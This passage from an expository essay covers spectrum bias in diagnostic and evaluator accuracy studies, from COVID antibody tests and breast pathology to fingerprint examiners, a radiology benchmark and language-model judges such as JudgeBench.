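Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) reports one for antibody tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. The blood came from a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county hit hard by the first wave. The researchers tested 856 people and weighted the results to represent all 4,185 who had given complete data.

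The team used a neutralisation assay as the reference standard. It measures how far serum can be diluted before it stops blocking half of the infections in a dish of cells. They used a stand-in virus carrying the coronavirus's spike protein, and counted values of 20 or more as positive. Then they removed all 241 samples with values between 1 and 100, which left 615 that were clearly negative or clearly positive, and repeated all their estimates. They had fixed the range in advance and made the comparison only once, so they could not have picked the limits that gave the most striking result.

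In the table, the first figure in each cell is for all 856 samples and the second is for the 615 clear ones. The positive and negative predictive values are the shares of positive and negative results, respectively, that are right. IgG, IgA and IgM are classes of antibody.

| Test | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Positive predictive value (%) | Negative predictive value (%) | Cohen's kappa |
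|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2 → 99.5 | 99.7 → 100.0 | 96.9 → 99.7 | 99.7 → 100.0 | 0.97 → 1.00 |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9 → 100.0 | 99.7 → 99.9 | 96.3 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 100.0 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| YHLO | 85.3 → 95.9 | 99.4 → 99.5 | 93.5 → 94.9 | 98.6 → 99.6 | 0.86 → 0.96 |
| In-house, IgG | 89.2 → 98.2 | 98.9 → 99.1 | 88.8 → 91.5 | 99.0 → 99.8 | 0.89 → 0.97 |
| In-house, any of the three classes | 92.2 → 99.1 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 63.4 → 64.8 | 99.2 → 99.9 | 0.87 → 0.92 |
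| In-house, IgM alone | 10.4 → 16.5 | 99.3 → 99.4 | 58.3 → 73.4 | 92.2 → 92.7 | 0.11 → 0.20 |
| In-house, IgA alone | 24.5 → 32.1 | 96.7 → 96.3 | 40.8 → 44.7 | 93.2 → 93.8 | 0.23 → 0.33 |

Sensitivity rose for every test, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Specificity hardly changed, and for the IgA test it fell slightly. Most specificities were already close to 100%, so they had little room to rise. The YHLO test missed 15% of positive samples in the full set and 4% in the clear set.

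Removing the hard samples also changed the order of the two best tests. Roche's spike test had the higher sensitivity on the full set, but its nucleoprotein test scored higher on the clear samples, with a perfect score. That lead is well within the margin of error, so the borderline samples were needed to tell which test was better.

The manufacturers reported sensitivities of 99.5% and 98.8% for the two Roche tests and 97.3% for YHLO, similar to the figures from the clear samples. Early in the pandemic, developers mostly had blood from patients with symptoms and a confirmed infection, some of them in hospital, and blood taken before the virus existed. The similarity supports the idea that spectrum bias inflated the published figures, although the manufacturers also used a different reference standard.

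This experiment is the closest medical equivalent to building a gold set from clear items only, but it may overstate how badly the tests did on the borderline samples. A sample with a true value near 20 could fall on either side of the cutoff if the laboratory repeated the neutralisation assay. Some of the apparent errors in that range may therefore have been errors in the reference standard. Removing the borderline samples removed these along with the tests' own errors, and the study cannot separate the two kinds.

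Leaving out unclear test results has a similar effect to leaving out unclear patients. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of computed tomography (CT) scans of the heart's arteries, in which calcium deposits make some stretches of artery unreadable. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a test ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The area was 0.93 when they counted each unreadable result as an error, and between 0.96 and 0.99 when they treated those results in other ways, such as dropping them. Counting every unreadable scan as an error is harsh, since a doctor would usually order another test, but dropping those scans leaves the scanner's failures out of the accuracy estimate.

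Researchers can also identify hard cases by doctors' own uncertainty. Emergency departments use a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone, to tell whether heart failure is making a patient breathless. At the usual cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76% in one large group of patients. Among patients whom doctors had judged to have an intermediate chance of heart failure, the combined results of several studies showed a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 55%. In this group, where doctors most needed its help, the test correctly ruled out heart failure in only just over half of the patients who didn't have it.

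### The same infection in two countries

Case mix can differ even when nobody has selected patients badly. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists looked for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples under a microscope, and the team checked their results against a DNA test on tissue from the same part of the stomach. Microscopy found 100 of 104 infections in Portugal, a sensitivity of 96.2%, and 63 of 95 in Mozambique, or 66.3%.

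The likely cause is that the Mozambican patients carried fewer bacteria. Among the infections that both methods detected, 20.6% in Mozambique were mild, compared with 5.0% in Portugal. The real difference may be larger, because these percentages leave out the infections that microscopy missed, which probably involved few bacteria.

The two groups also differed in other ways. The Portuguese were shipyard workers, nearly all men, who had volunteered for a survey, while the Mozambicans were hospital outpatients, two-thirds of them women. Nearly a third of the Mozambicans reported earlier treatment to eradicate the bacterium, but leaving them out barely changed the result. The laboratories ran the DNA test on frozen tissue in Portugal and on preserved tissue in Mozambique, where it may have missed some infections. Lunet and colleagues argue that any misses would mean microscopy was even less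 sensitive there than measured. That holds if microscopy missed those infections too, which is likely if they involved few bacteria. The same experienced pathologists examined both sets of slides by the same criteria, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result.

An error of this size can create a false finding. Microscopy alone found the infection in 95% of the Portuguese patients and 64% of the Mozambicans, which looks like a large difference between the countries. The DNA test found it in 98% and 93%.

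### Why the bias is not always flattering

Sensitivity and specificity often move in opposite directions between high-risk and low-risk groups. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain this with conditions such as diabetes, which doctors diagnose by applying a cutoff to a continuous measure, blood sugar. In a low-risk population, most people are far below the cutoff, and most of those above it are only just above. The healthy are easy to classify and the sick are hard, so specificity is high and sensitivity is low. In a high-risk population, more of the sick are far above the cutoff and more of the healthy are just below it, so sensitivity is higher and specificity is lower. When Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by moving the population's average with the cutoff fixed, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30%.

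A test validated in a hospital will therefore tend to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when family doctors use it for screening. The French smears fit this pattern. A screening programme that relied on the referral clinic's figures would expect far fewer missed cases, and far more false alarms, than it would actually have.

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, looked for this pattern in 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They excluded studies that had recruited patients and controls separately, because researchers set the prevalence in those. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were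 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence. An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses had also found that specificity fell, but it found no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Murad, Lin and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small to detect one.

A faulty reference standard can produce the same pattern even when the patients are equally hard to diagnose. Suppose a test is perfect, but the reference standard misclassifies 5% of sick people and 5% of healthy people. If half of the people tested have the disease, the test will appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. If only 5% have it, half of the people whom the reference standard labels as sick are healthy, so the test's apparent sensitivity is 50%, while its apparent specificity is 99.7%. Murad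 and colleagues list imperfect reference standards and differences in cut-offs among the possible explanations for their result. They show that measured accuracy changes with prevalence across a wide range of tests, but not how much of the change is due to differences in the patients.

### Whether tests are too variable to have an accuracy

Some statisticians have concluded that a test's accuracy depends on too many things to be predictable. One result that fits this view, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, comes from an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Its positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If blood pressure, age, sex, smoking and the choice of clinic can all change a test's accuracy, a single published figure may not describe any particular patient. Critics have suggested reporting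 the probability of disease after the test instead.

Elie and Coste reply that many of the apparent influences are not separate. Smoking, education and European origin each seemed to affect the accuracy of routine smear readings when considered alone. Specificity, for example, was 91% among women of European origin and 81% among other women. But when they put all the factors into one statistical model, only three had an independent effect on sensitivity and specificity: age, the clinic setting, and infection with human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. The virus changes the appearance of cells, which is an obvious way for it to affect smear readings. Sensitivity was 95% in women with the virus and 64% in women without it, while specificity was 76% in women with the virus and 93% in those without it.

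The suggested alternative, the probability of disease after a test, transfers no better between settings because it depends on how common the disease was before testing. Among women with a positive smear, 79% had the disease in the referral clinic and 41% in routine screening. Much of that gap would exist even if the smear were equally accurate in both settings.

The reply also has limits. Researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, and dividing patients into groups leaves few in each. Only 73 women in the smear study had disease without the virus, so the 64% sensitivity in that group has a 95% interval of about 53% to 74%. The label "referral clinic" also covers several factors, including how ill the women are and what the readers know about them, so the figure may not hold in another clinic.

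Accuracy measurements are still useful despite this variation. Roche's spike test had sensitivity and specificity above 97% even with all the borderline samples included, and the IgM test was poor on either set. A figure for a well-described group of patients is informative about similar patients, and it becomes less reliable as the patients differ more. Under current reporting rules, researchers should describe the severity of disease in their samples, but people who summarise the studies often ignore it. Of the 92 systematic reviews Murad and colleagues drew data from, 14 discussed spectrum effects as a possible influence on accuracy, and seven analysed their results by prevalence.

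## Human examiners on easy and hard cases

Much of medicine and forensic science depends on a trained person looking at an image and deciding what it shows. Researchers have measured how accurate these examiners are by giving many of them the same cases. Some of these tests use mostly easy cases, and others use mostly hard ones.

### Breast biopsies

Pathologists sort breast tissue into categories that blend into one another. Invasive carcinoma has spread into the surrounding tissue. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the cancerous cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Atypia raises a woman's risk of developing cancer, and anything milder than atypia is benign. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues tested 115 pathologists from eight US states on 240 biopsies, with one slide for each biopsy. Each pathologist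 read 60 slides, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses.

Three internationally recognised experts supplied the answer key. They read all 240 slides independently and agreed on 180. According to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, they settled the other 60 in meetings, where they looked at the slides together through a shared microscope and discussed them until all three agreed.

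| Panel's final diagnosis | Slides | Pathologists who agreed | Chose something milder | Chose something more serious | Panel's own first readings that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive carcinoma | 23 | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |

Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel 75% of the time. This figure depends on the case mix, and Elmore's team deliberately included extra atypia and DCIS to get precise estimates for them. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4% to 10% of American breast biopsies, while nearly a quarter of biopsies show invasive cancer. If 24% of cases are invasive, 7% are atypia and the rest are DCIS or benign, the rates in the table give overall agreement of 84% to 86%. Halasey, in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises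 public anxiety and professional frustration*, describes pathologists' dismay at the original result, which seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of their readings might be wrong.

The panel chose the slide that best showed each diagnosis, which probably made the cases clearer than usual and could have raised agreement. But the pathologists could not order extra stains, look at further slides or ask a colleague, as they can at work, and this could have lowered it.

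The way a study chooses its cases has a large effect on how often pathologists mistake benign tissue for DCIS. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label* summarises a review that grouped studies by how they chose their cases. In six studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, pathologists made this mistake on 0% to 3.2% of benign lesions. In five studies of cases that doctors had sent for a second opinion, the range was 0% to 34.5%. The 34.5% may come from one small or unusual study, but a higher error rate is expected in these cases because doctors seek second opinions when they are in doubt.

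### What accuracy means for atypia

The 48% for atypia could mean that pathologists often get it wrong, or that the category has no clear boundaries. The panel's own first readings support the second explanation. Across all the slides, 70 first readings differed from the panel's final diagnosis, and 43 of those were on slides with a final diagnosis of atypia. If all 60 disputes were between the four categories, each disputed slide had at least one such reading, so the 27 on other slides can account for at most 27 disputes. The experts would then have initially disagreed on between 33 and 43 of the 72 atypia slides.

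The participating pathologists also disagreed with each other. Of the 27 who read one atypia slide, 13 called it atypia, nine called it benign and five called it DCIS, so any single reference diagnosis would have matched at most 13 of them. Elmore and colleagues found 17 disputed slides on which the pathologists' most common diagnosis differed from the panel's. Agreement with the reference diagnoses hardly changed when they adopted the pathologists' diagnosis for those slides or dropped the slides.

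What later happened to each woman might be a better reference standard, but Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict this better than the other pathologists' do. Follow-up can also fail to settle individual cases. El Sheikh and colleagues chose only women whose next tissue removal showed no atypia and whose next mammogram was normal, and their 13 experts disagreed about several of the original samples. The follow-up results fit either reading of those samples, since atypia only raises the risk of cancer and the biopsy may have removed all the atypia. The 48% is therefore better described as agreement with one expert panel than as accuracy. Agreement and accuracy are much closer for invasive cancer, where the panel hardly disagreed even at first.

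The pathologists could partly predict where they would disagree with the panel. They agreed with it 81% of the time on slides they rated as less difficult and 62% of the time on those they rated as more difficult. Even on the slides that seemed easier, they still disagreed with the panel 19% of the time.

### Fingerprints from known fingers

Fingerprint researchers can avoid an uncertain answer key by collecting prints from known people. After the FBI misidentified a print in its investigation of the 2004 Madrid bombings, a review committee at its laboratory recommended testing examiners this way. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind people leave unintentionally on things they touch, and an exemplar,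 taken deliberately from a known person.

Specialists chose latent prints and matching exemplars that covered a broad range of quality, including some barely usable latent prints. For the non-matching pairs, they used difficult lookalikes from searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people. Most examiners who answered a survey agreed that the prints were representative of casework.

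Examiners first decided whether a latent print was good enough to use. Among the prints they considered good enough to identify someone, they wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, or 0.15%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of matching pairs, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Part of the difference is probably because examiners regard a false match as the worse mistake, since it can implicate an innocent person. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a later study of palm prints with a similar imbalance, with rates of 0.7% for false matches and 9.5% for matches wrongly ruled out.

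The wrong exclusions clustered on particular pairs. One exemplar was so distorted that 15 of the 18 examiners who saw the pair ruled out a match, and none identified it correctly. If the error were equally likely on every matching pair, two examiners working separately would both make it about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual rate at 0.85%, which is higher because examiners tend to make this error on the same pairs. A second examiner still catches most of these errors, but is least likely to catch them on the hardest pairs.

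False matches were harder to predict. On five of the six pairs involved, a large majority of examiners correctly ruled out a match, and the examiners who made the errors rated only two of the comparisons as difficult. However, four of the five latent prints came from galvanised metal treated with the same chemicals, which often made the ridges look light instead of dark. Six errors are too few to show whether that surface was the cause.

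### How "inconclusive" answers change the error rate

Examiners may also call a comparison inconclusive, and the error rate depends heavily on how researchers count those answers. The table applies three counting rules to the prints that examiners considered good enough to identify someone. The top row gives the rates that Ulery and colleagues reported, and the other rows follow from their other published figures.

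| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, matching pairs | Error rate, non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as comparisons but not as errors | 7.5% | 0.15% |
| Leave them out | about 11% | about 0.17% |
| Count them as errors | about 39% | about 12% |

Under the rule in the top row, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" to everything has an error rate of zero. One examiner in the study came fairly close to this, making no wrong exclusions but giving correct verdicts on only 5% of the usable non-matching pairs and 16% of the matching ones. Examiners are more likely to answer "inconclusive" when a comparison is hard, so they avoid many potential errors while those comparisons still count in the total.

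Counting every inconclusive answer as an error is unfair to examiners who are right that a print is too smudged to support a conclusion. Ulery and colleagues point out that there is no objective standard for when a print is good enough, so they could only compare examiners with one another. In 4.8% of decisions on matching pairs, an examiner failed to identify a match that most others identified.

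An examiner's threshold for giving a firm answer rather than an inconclusive one can also shift over time. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* adds that researchers know little about where examiners set this threshold in real cases. If examiners give firm answers more readily in real cases than in tests, the tests will understate their error rate at work.

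In *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues, 2014), 56 examiners had up to three minutes to decide whether each pair of prints matched, and they could not answer "inconclusive". They missed 14% of matches and declared a match on 3% of non-matching pairs, about 20 times the rate in the larger study. The time limit and the lack of the usual tools must have contributed, so the difference does not show exactly how many errors examiners avoid by answering "inconclusive". Kellman and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the profession's error rate.

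### Predicting which prints are difficult

Kellman and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether measurable features of the prints could predict errors. The pairs varied widely in difficulty. Every examiner gave the right answer on 118 of the 200, but only one of 12 did on the hardest pair.

Kellman and colleagues fitted a statistical model relating fingerprint examiners' accuracy to measurements such as contrast, ridge clarity and whether the latent print showed a delta, a triangular pattern where ridges meet. Clear ridges, strong contrast in the exemplar and a visible delta were associated with higher accuracy. Surprisingly, examiners did worse when the latent print was large relative to the exemplar. Kellman and colleagues suggest that a large print makes distinctive regions harder to pick out and gives a similar print from a different finger more places to match by chance.

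They then tried the method on 20 held-back pairs. It explained 64% of the variation in accuracy, and correctly sorted 15 of the pairs into those that every examiner got right and those that at least one got wrong. Calling all 20 pairs error-free would have been right for 12. Twenty pairs is a small test, but the method is useful because a laboratory could estimate how hard a comparison is without knowing its answer. The examiners' average difficulty rating for a pair also correlated with their accuracy on it (−0.50).

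### The dispute over proficiency tests

Many crime laboratories check their examiners every year with commercial proficiency tests, and examiners cite their results in court as evidence of competence. Max, Cavise and Gutierrez (2019) challenged this use of the results in *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing* by taking the tests themselves. The three work for the public defender's office in Chicago and have no formal training in comparing fingerprints. Between them they gave the consensus answer on 33 of 36 comparisons and made no false matches.

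Defence lawyers have an interest in showing that such tests are easy, and 36 comparisons is a small sample. Even so, the result weakens the case for using a perfect score to show expertise, because a test that untrained people nearly pass provides little evidence of how well an examiner performs on difficult prints. It could still identify an examiner who is incompetent even at easy comparisons.

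Examiners have mixed views on how well proficiency tests represent casework. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* surveyed 198 examiners who had just taken a test from Collaborative Testing Services, a commercial provider. They found the test relatively easy but representative of casework, and its prints scored highly on a computer measure of quality. Both opinions could be right if most casework is easy. But in a separate survey of 322 examiners, the test items that most resembled casework were the hardest and had the poorest prints, which suggests that the rest of the test was easier than real work.

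Test providers have practical reasons for avoiding hard items. Every laboratory has to receive nearly the same sample, which limits how closely a mass-produced test can imitate a crime scene. One provider has complained that when laboratories disagree about a sample, people blame the test's design or the profession, even if the sample faithfully reproduces the original. That provider also says the forensic community prefers easy tests. This creates the same pressure to drop disputed items that affects gold sets elsewhere.

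Defenders of routine testing can also point out that it serves another purpose, since a test that every competent examiner should pass can reveal poor training, faulty equipment or a breakdown in procedure. Finding where a method starts to fail requires samples near its limits, and laboratories would have to accept that competent people will get some of them wrong. Routine tests become misleading when someone uses their quality-control pass rates to estimate the error rate on difficult evidence.

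### Police officers identifying drugged drivers

American police forces train some officers as drug recognition experts, who examine drivers suspected of being impaired and judge whether drugs have impaired them and, if so, which kind. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* (Kane, 2013) reviews the three studies that prosecutors most often cite to support these judgements. Kane assessed the studies alone, and has given expert testimony on the accuracy of police sobriety tests for free or for a nominal fee.

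In a 1985 laboratory study, researchers gave healthy young men known doses of drugs, and officers then examined the men. For every drug tested at more than one dose, officers were worse at spotting the lower dose. The study's headline figure was that 98.7% of the men whom officers judged intoxicated had received an active drug. Kane objects that the highlighted results came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level, and that officers knew beforehand which categories of drug they might see.

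The drop at lower doses is direct evidence of a spectrum effect, because the researchers controlled the dose. But part of the drop may come from the answer key. They counted anyone who had received a drug as impaired, whatever the dose, so an officer who correctly judged that a small dose had no noticeable effect would have been marked wrong.

The other two studies took place in the field. In Los Angeles in 1986, ordinary officers had already arrested the drivers on suspicion of drug use, and a brief further check removed anyone who did not seem impaired. The study then left out drivers whom the drug recognition experts judged unimpaired. When the experts said drugs were present, blood tests confirmed it 94% of the time. But 162 of the 173 drivers in the sample, or 94%, had drugs in their blood. Kane notes that officers who tossed a coin for each driver would also have been right in 94% of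 the cases they called positive.

Success varied greatly by drug. Officers detected 91% of cases involving phencyclidine (PCP) but only 19% of those involving cocaine, and Kane considers even these figures too high. A 1994 study of police records in Phoenix reported that laboratory tests supported 83.5% of officers' decisions. A decision counted as supported if any one of the officer's predictions matched, and officers correctly predicted the laboratory's findings in only 43% of subjects.

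Kane calls using drivers who had already been arrested "forensic spectrum bias", because their impairment was the easiest to see. Officers normally examine suspects, however, so a sample of suspects is somewhat like the target cases. The extra screening and the removal of drivers judged unimpaired are more serious faults. Without the removed drivers, nobody can calculate how often officers clear a sober suspect, the rate most relevant to an innocent driver's defence.

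### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiologists have also built a test made up entirely of difficult cases. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected difficult cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists selected 50 of them. Each case had to be complex but have a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, so the selectors rejected cases with many plausible diagnoses.

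Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per image. A partly correct answer earned half marks. The models were tested in August 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones.

| Readers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

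The trainees' overall score is doubtful because it is lower than their average on every part of the test. Datta and colleagues report averages of 57% on CT scans, 58% on MRI scans and 53% on X-rays, which would give about 56% overall. GPT-5's averages on the same three parts are consistent with its overall score of 30%. The trainees scored higher than every model on either figure, but the gap between them and the qualified radiologists is uncertain.

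Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the set has spectrum bias, and that they wanted to find the models' limits rather than represent routine work. Applying these scores to everyday scans would probably understate the accuracy of both people and models, and a hospital could reject a reader that is good enough for common conditions. The lack of clinical history also lowers the scores relative to routine practice, where doctors usually know why a patient needed the scan. The 75% agreement on breast slides similarly made pathologists look worse than they probably are in routine practice.

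The scores could still overstate accuracy on some real cases, because the selectors left out images that support several diagnoses. Every case also requires a specific diagnosis, so the set is a poor measure of how often a reader would see disease in a healthy patient. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for GPT-5's score runs from 20% to 42%.

Difficult cases are useful for distinguishing readers who might score similarly on an easy set. They can also show whether a proposed improvement works where it is most needed. When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high in separate runs, its average response time increased from 10 seconds to 66 and its score rose from 25% to 26%.

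## Language-model judges on questions they cannot solve

Researchers can ask a language model a question, grade its answer, and then have the same model judge other answers to that question. This lets them check whether an evaluator fails on cases it cannot solve itself, which is hard to find out about a pathologist or a fingerprint examiner. Researchers did this in two experiments with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and other models of its time.

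### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) built its gold set from college-level multiple-choice questions, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests, all of which already had answer keys. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept only the questions on which the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer. Of 1,400 multiple-choice questions, 347 met this condition. The final set has 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Of these, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

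Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in a pair, a judge cannot rely on differences in style. Correct and wrong answers also average almost the same length, at 562 and 561 tokens (word fragments). One pair concerns the capacity of a noisy communication channel with a limit on its output power. The wrong answer counts all the output power as signal, while the correct one first subtracts the noise. Both then use the same formula and look equally competent.

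GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 50.9% of pairs when prompted only for a verdict, and in 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 47.1%. The best judge was o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. It scored 70.6% at its lowest effort setting and 80.9% at its highest.

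Tan and colleagues ran several of these judges on older gold sets too, with the same prompt and the same scoring rule.

| Gold set | What the key records | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which answer follows the instructions | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| MT-Bench | Human preference | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | Which answer follows the instructions | 70.7% | 72.2% |
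| FairEval | Human preference | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| LLMEval2 | Human preference | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 56.6% | 64.3% |

A team that validated GPT-4o on the easiest of these sets would expect it to fail on 9 pairs in 100, but it failed on 43 in 100 on JudgeBench. But Claude's score on JudgeBench is only one or two points below its scores on FairEval and LLMEval2. Those two sets record preferences, so the low scores on them may come more from ambiguity than from difficulty.

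The team also had four of the models solve the JudgeBench questions, and each model's accuracy as a solver was close to its accuracy as a judge:

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all pairs | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
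| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The best solver was also the best judge, and the worst solver was the worst judge, but the close match between the total solving and judging scores is partly a coincidence. All four models were much better at solving coding problems than at judging solutions to them. In mathematics they were better at judging, by 16 points in GPT-4o's case, so the two differences largely cancel in the totals. GPT-4o's solving score was also certain to be in the middle range, because the team kept only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The totals also do not show whether a judge failed on the same questions that it could not solve.

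### What counts as chance with paired answers

Tan and colleagues put random guessing at 50% and conclude that GPT-4o with the plain prompt did no better than that. This comparison is misleading, because each judge sees every pair in both orders and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. The score of a judge that knows nothing therefore depends on how it guesses:

| How an uninformed judge chooses | Expected score |
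|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each verdict | 25% |
| Always picks the answer shown first | 0% |
| Always sticks to one answer, for a reason unrelated to correctness | 50% |

Some judges can also declare a tie, and they get credit for one tie plus one correct verdict. Under this rule, independent random guessing scores at most 33%, which it reaches by choosing each of the three options with equal probability.

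Real judges behave in some of these ways. Mistral 7B, a small open model, picked the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%. With another prompt, it declared a tie 618 times and scored 6.6%. The model was useless as a judge, but its low scores do not mean that it preferred wrong answers.

For a judge that never declares a tie, every contradictory pair of verdicts contains exactly one correct verdict, so

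share of single verdicts that are correct = score + ½ × (share of pairs with contradictory verdicts)

A judge that guesses will average 50% on this measure, however it guesses. The larger of two judges that the company Skywork trained for the task scored 57.4% and contradicted itself on 18.3% of pairs. So about 67% of its single verdicts were correct, and it was right on 70% of the pairs where it was consistent.

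Tan and colleagues report how often these specially trained judges contradicted themselves, but do not report this for GPT-4o. GPT-4o could not declare ties with the plain prompt, so between 51% and 75% of its single verdicts were correct, depending on how often it contradicted itself. If it contradicted itself on a fifth of pairs, the figure would be 61%. "Near random" is accurate only if GPT-4o almost never contradicted itself.

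The rule also complicates comparisons between kinds of evaluator. A reward model, usually used to guide the training of other models, gives each answer a numerical score. It scores the two answers separately, so their order cannot affect the result and its chance level is 50%. One of Skywork's reward models scored 64.3%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude may have lost points for inconsistent verdicts, in which case more than 64.3% of its individual verdicts were correct.

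### The effect of who wrote the answers

Choosing questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable makes JudgeBench especially hard for GPT-4o. To measure this effect, JudgeBench includes a second set of 270 pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
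| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

Claude's accuracy fell by almost 20 points on its own pairs, while the other judges' fell by between 1 and 7. The second set has a larger share of knowledge questions, but that explains very little of Claude's drop, since reweighting its original scores to the new mix of subjects gives 63.8%. Most of the drop must come from selecting questions that Claude answers unreliably, or from Claude's difficulty in recognizing its own mistakes.

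GPT-4o did no better on Claude's pairs than on its own. Tan and colleagues suggest that Claude is the stronger reasoner and so writes pairs that are harder for every judge. Even so, the ranking reversed, with Claude leading GPT-4o by 8 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailing it by 9 on Claude's. A choice between these two judges based on JudgeBench would therefore depend partly on which model wrote the answers.

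### Finance questions graded by experts

In *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues compared each judge's performance on questions it had solved and questions it had not. Nine financial analysts wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years for a total of $21,000. It pays $3,000 at the start, and nine months of the lease fall in the first accounting year. Under the relevant standard, the company spreads the cost evenly and records an expense of $7,875 for that year. A judge that did not know the rule might accept an answer of $3,000, the amount paid at the start.

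The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose reference answers they had corrected, and collected answers to all 200 questions from six models. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers using the reference answers, and marked an answer incorrect if it contained any error. After dropping the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict, the researchers formed 604 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer from different models. Five of the six models then served as judges.

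These judges also saw each pair in both orders, but contradictory verdicts counted as a tie, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. If a tie is treated as a third verdict that never appears in the answer key, kappa is 0 for a judge that tosses a coin each time, one that always picks the first answer, and one that chooses arbitrarily but sticks to its choice in both orders. A kappa of 0 is therefore easier to interpret than a score of 50% on JudgeBench.

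In the table, a judge "solved" a question if the human graders marked its own answer correct. Each judge worked without a reference answer, then with its own answer as the reference, and then with a human-written one.

| Judge | Solved: none | Solved: own | Solved: human | Unsolved: none | Unsolved: own | Unsolved: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
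| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
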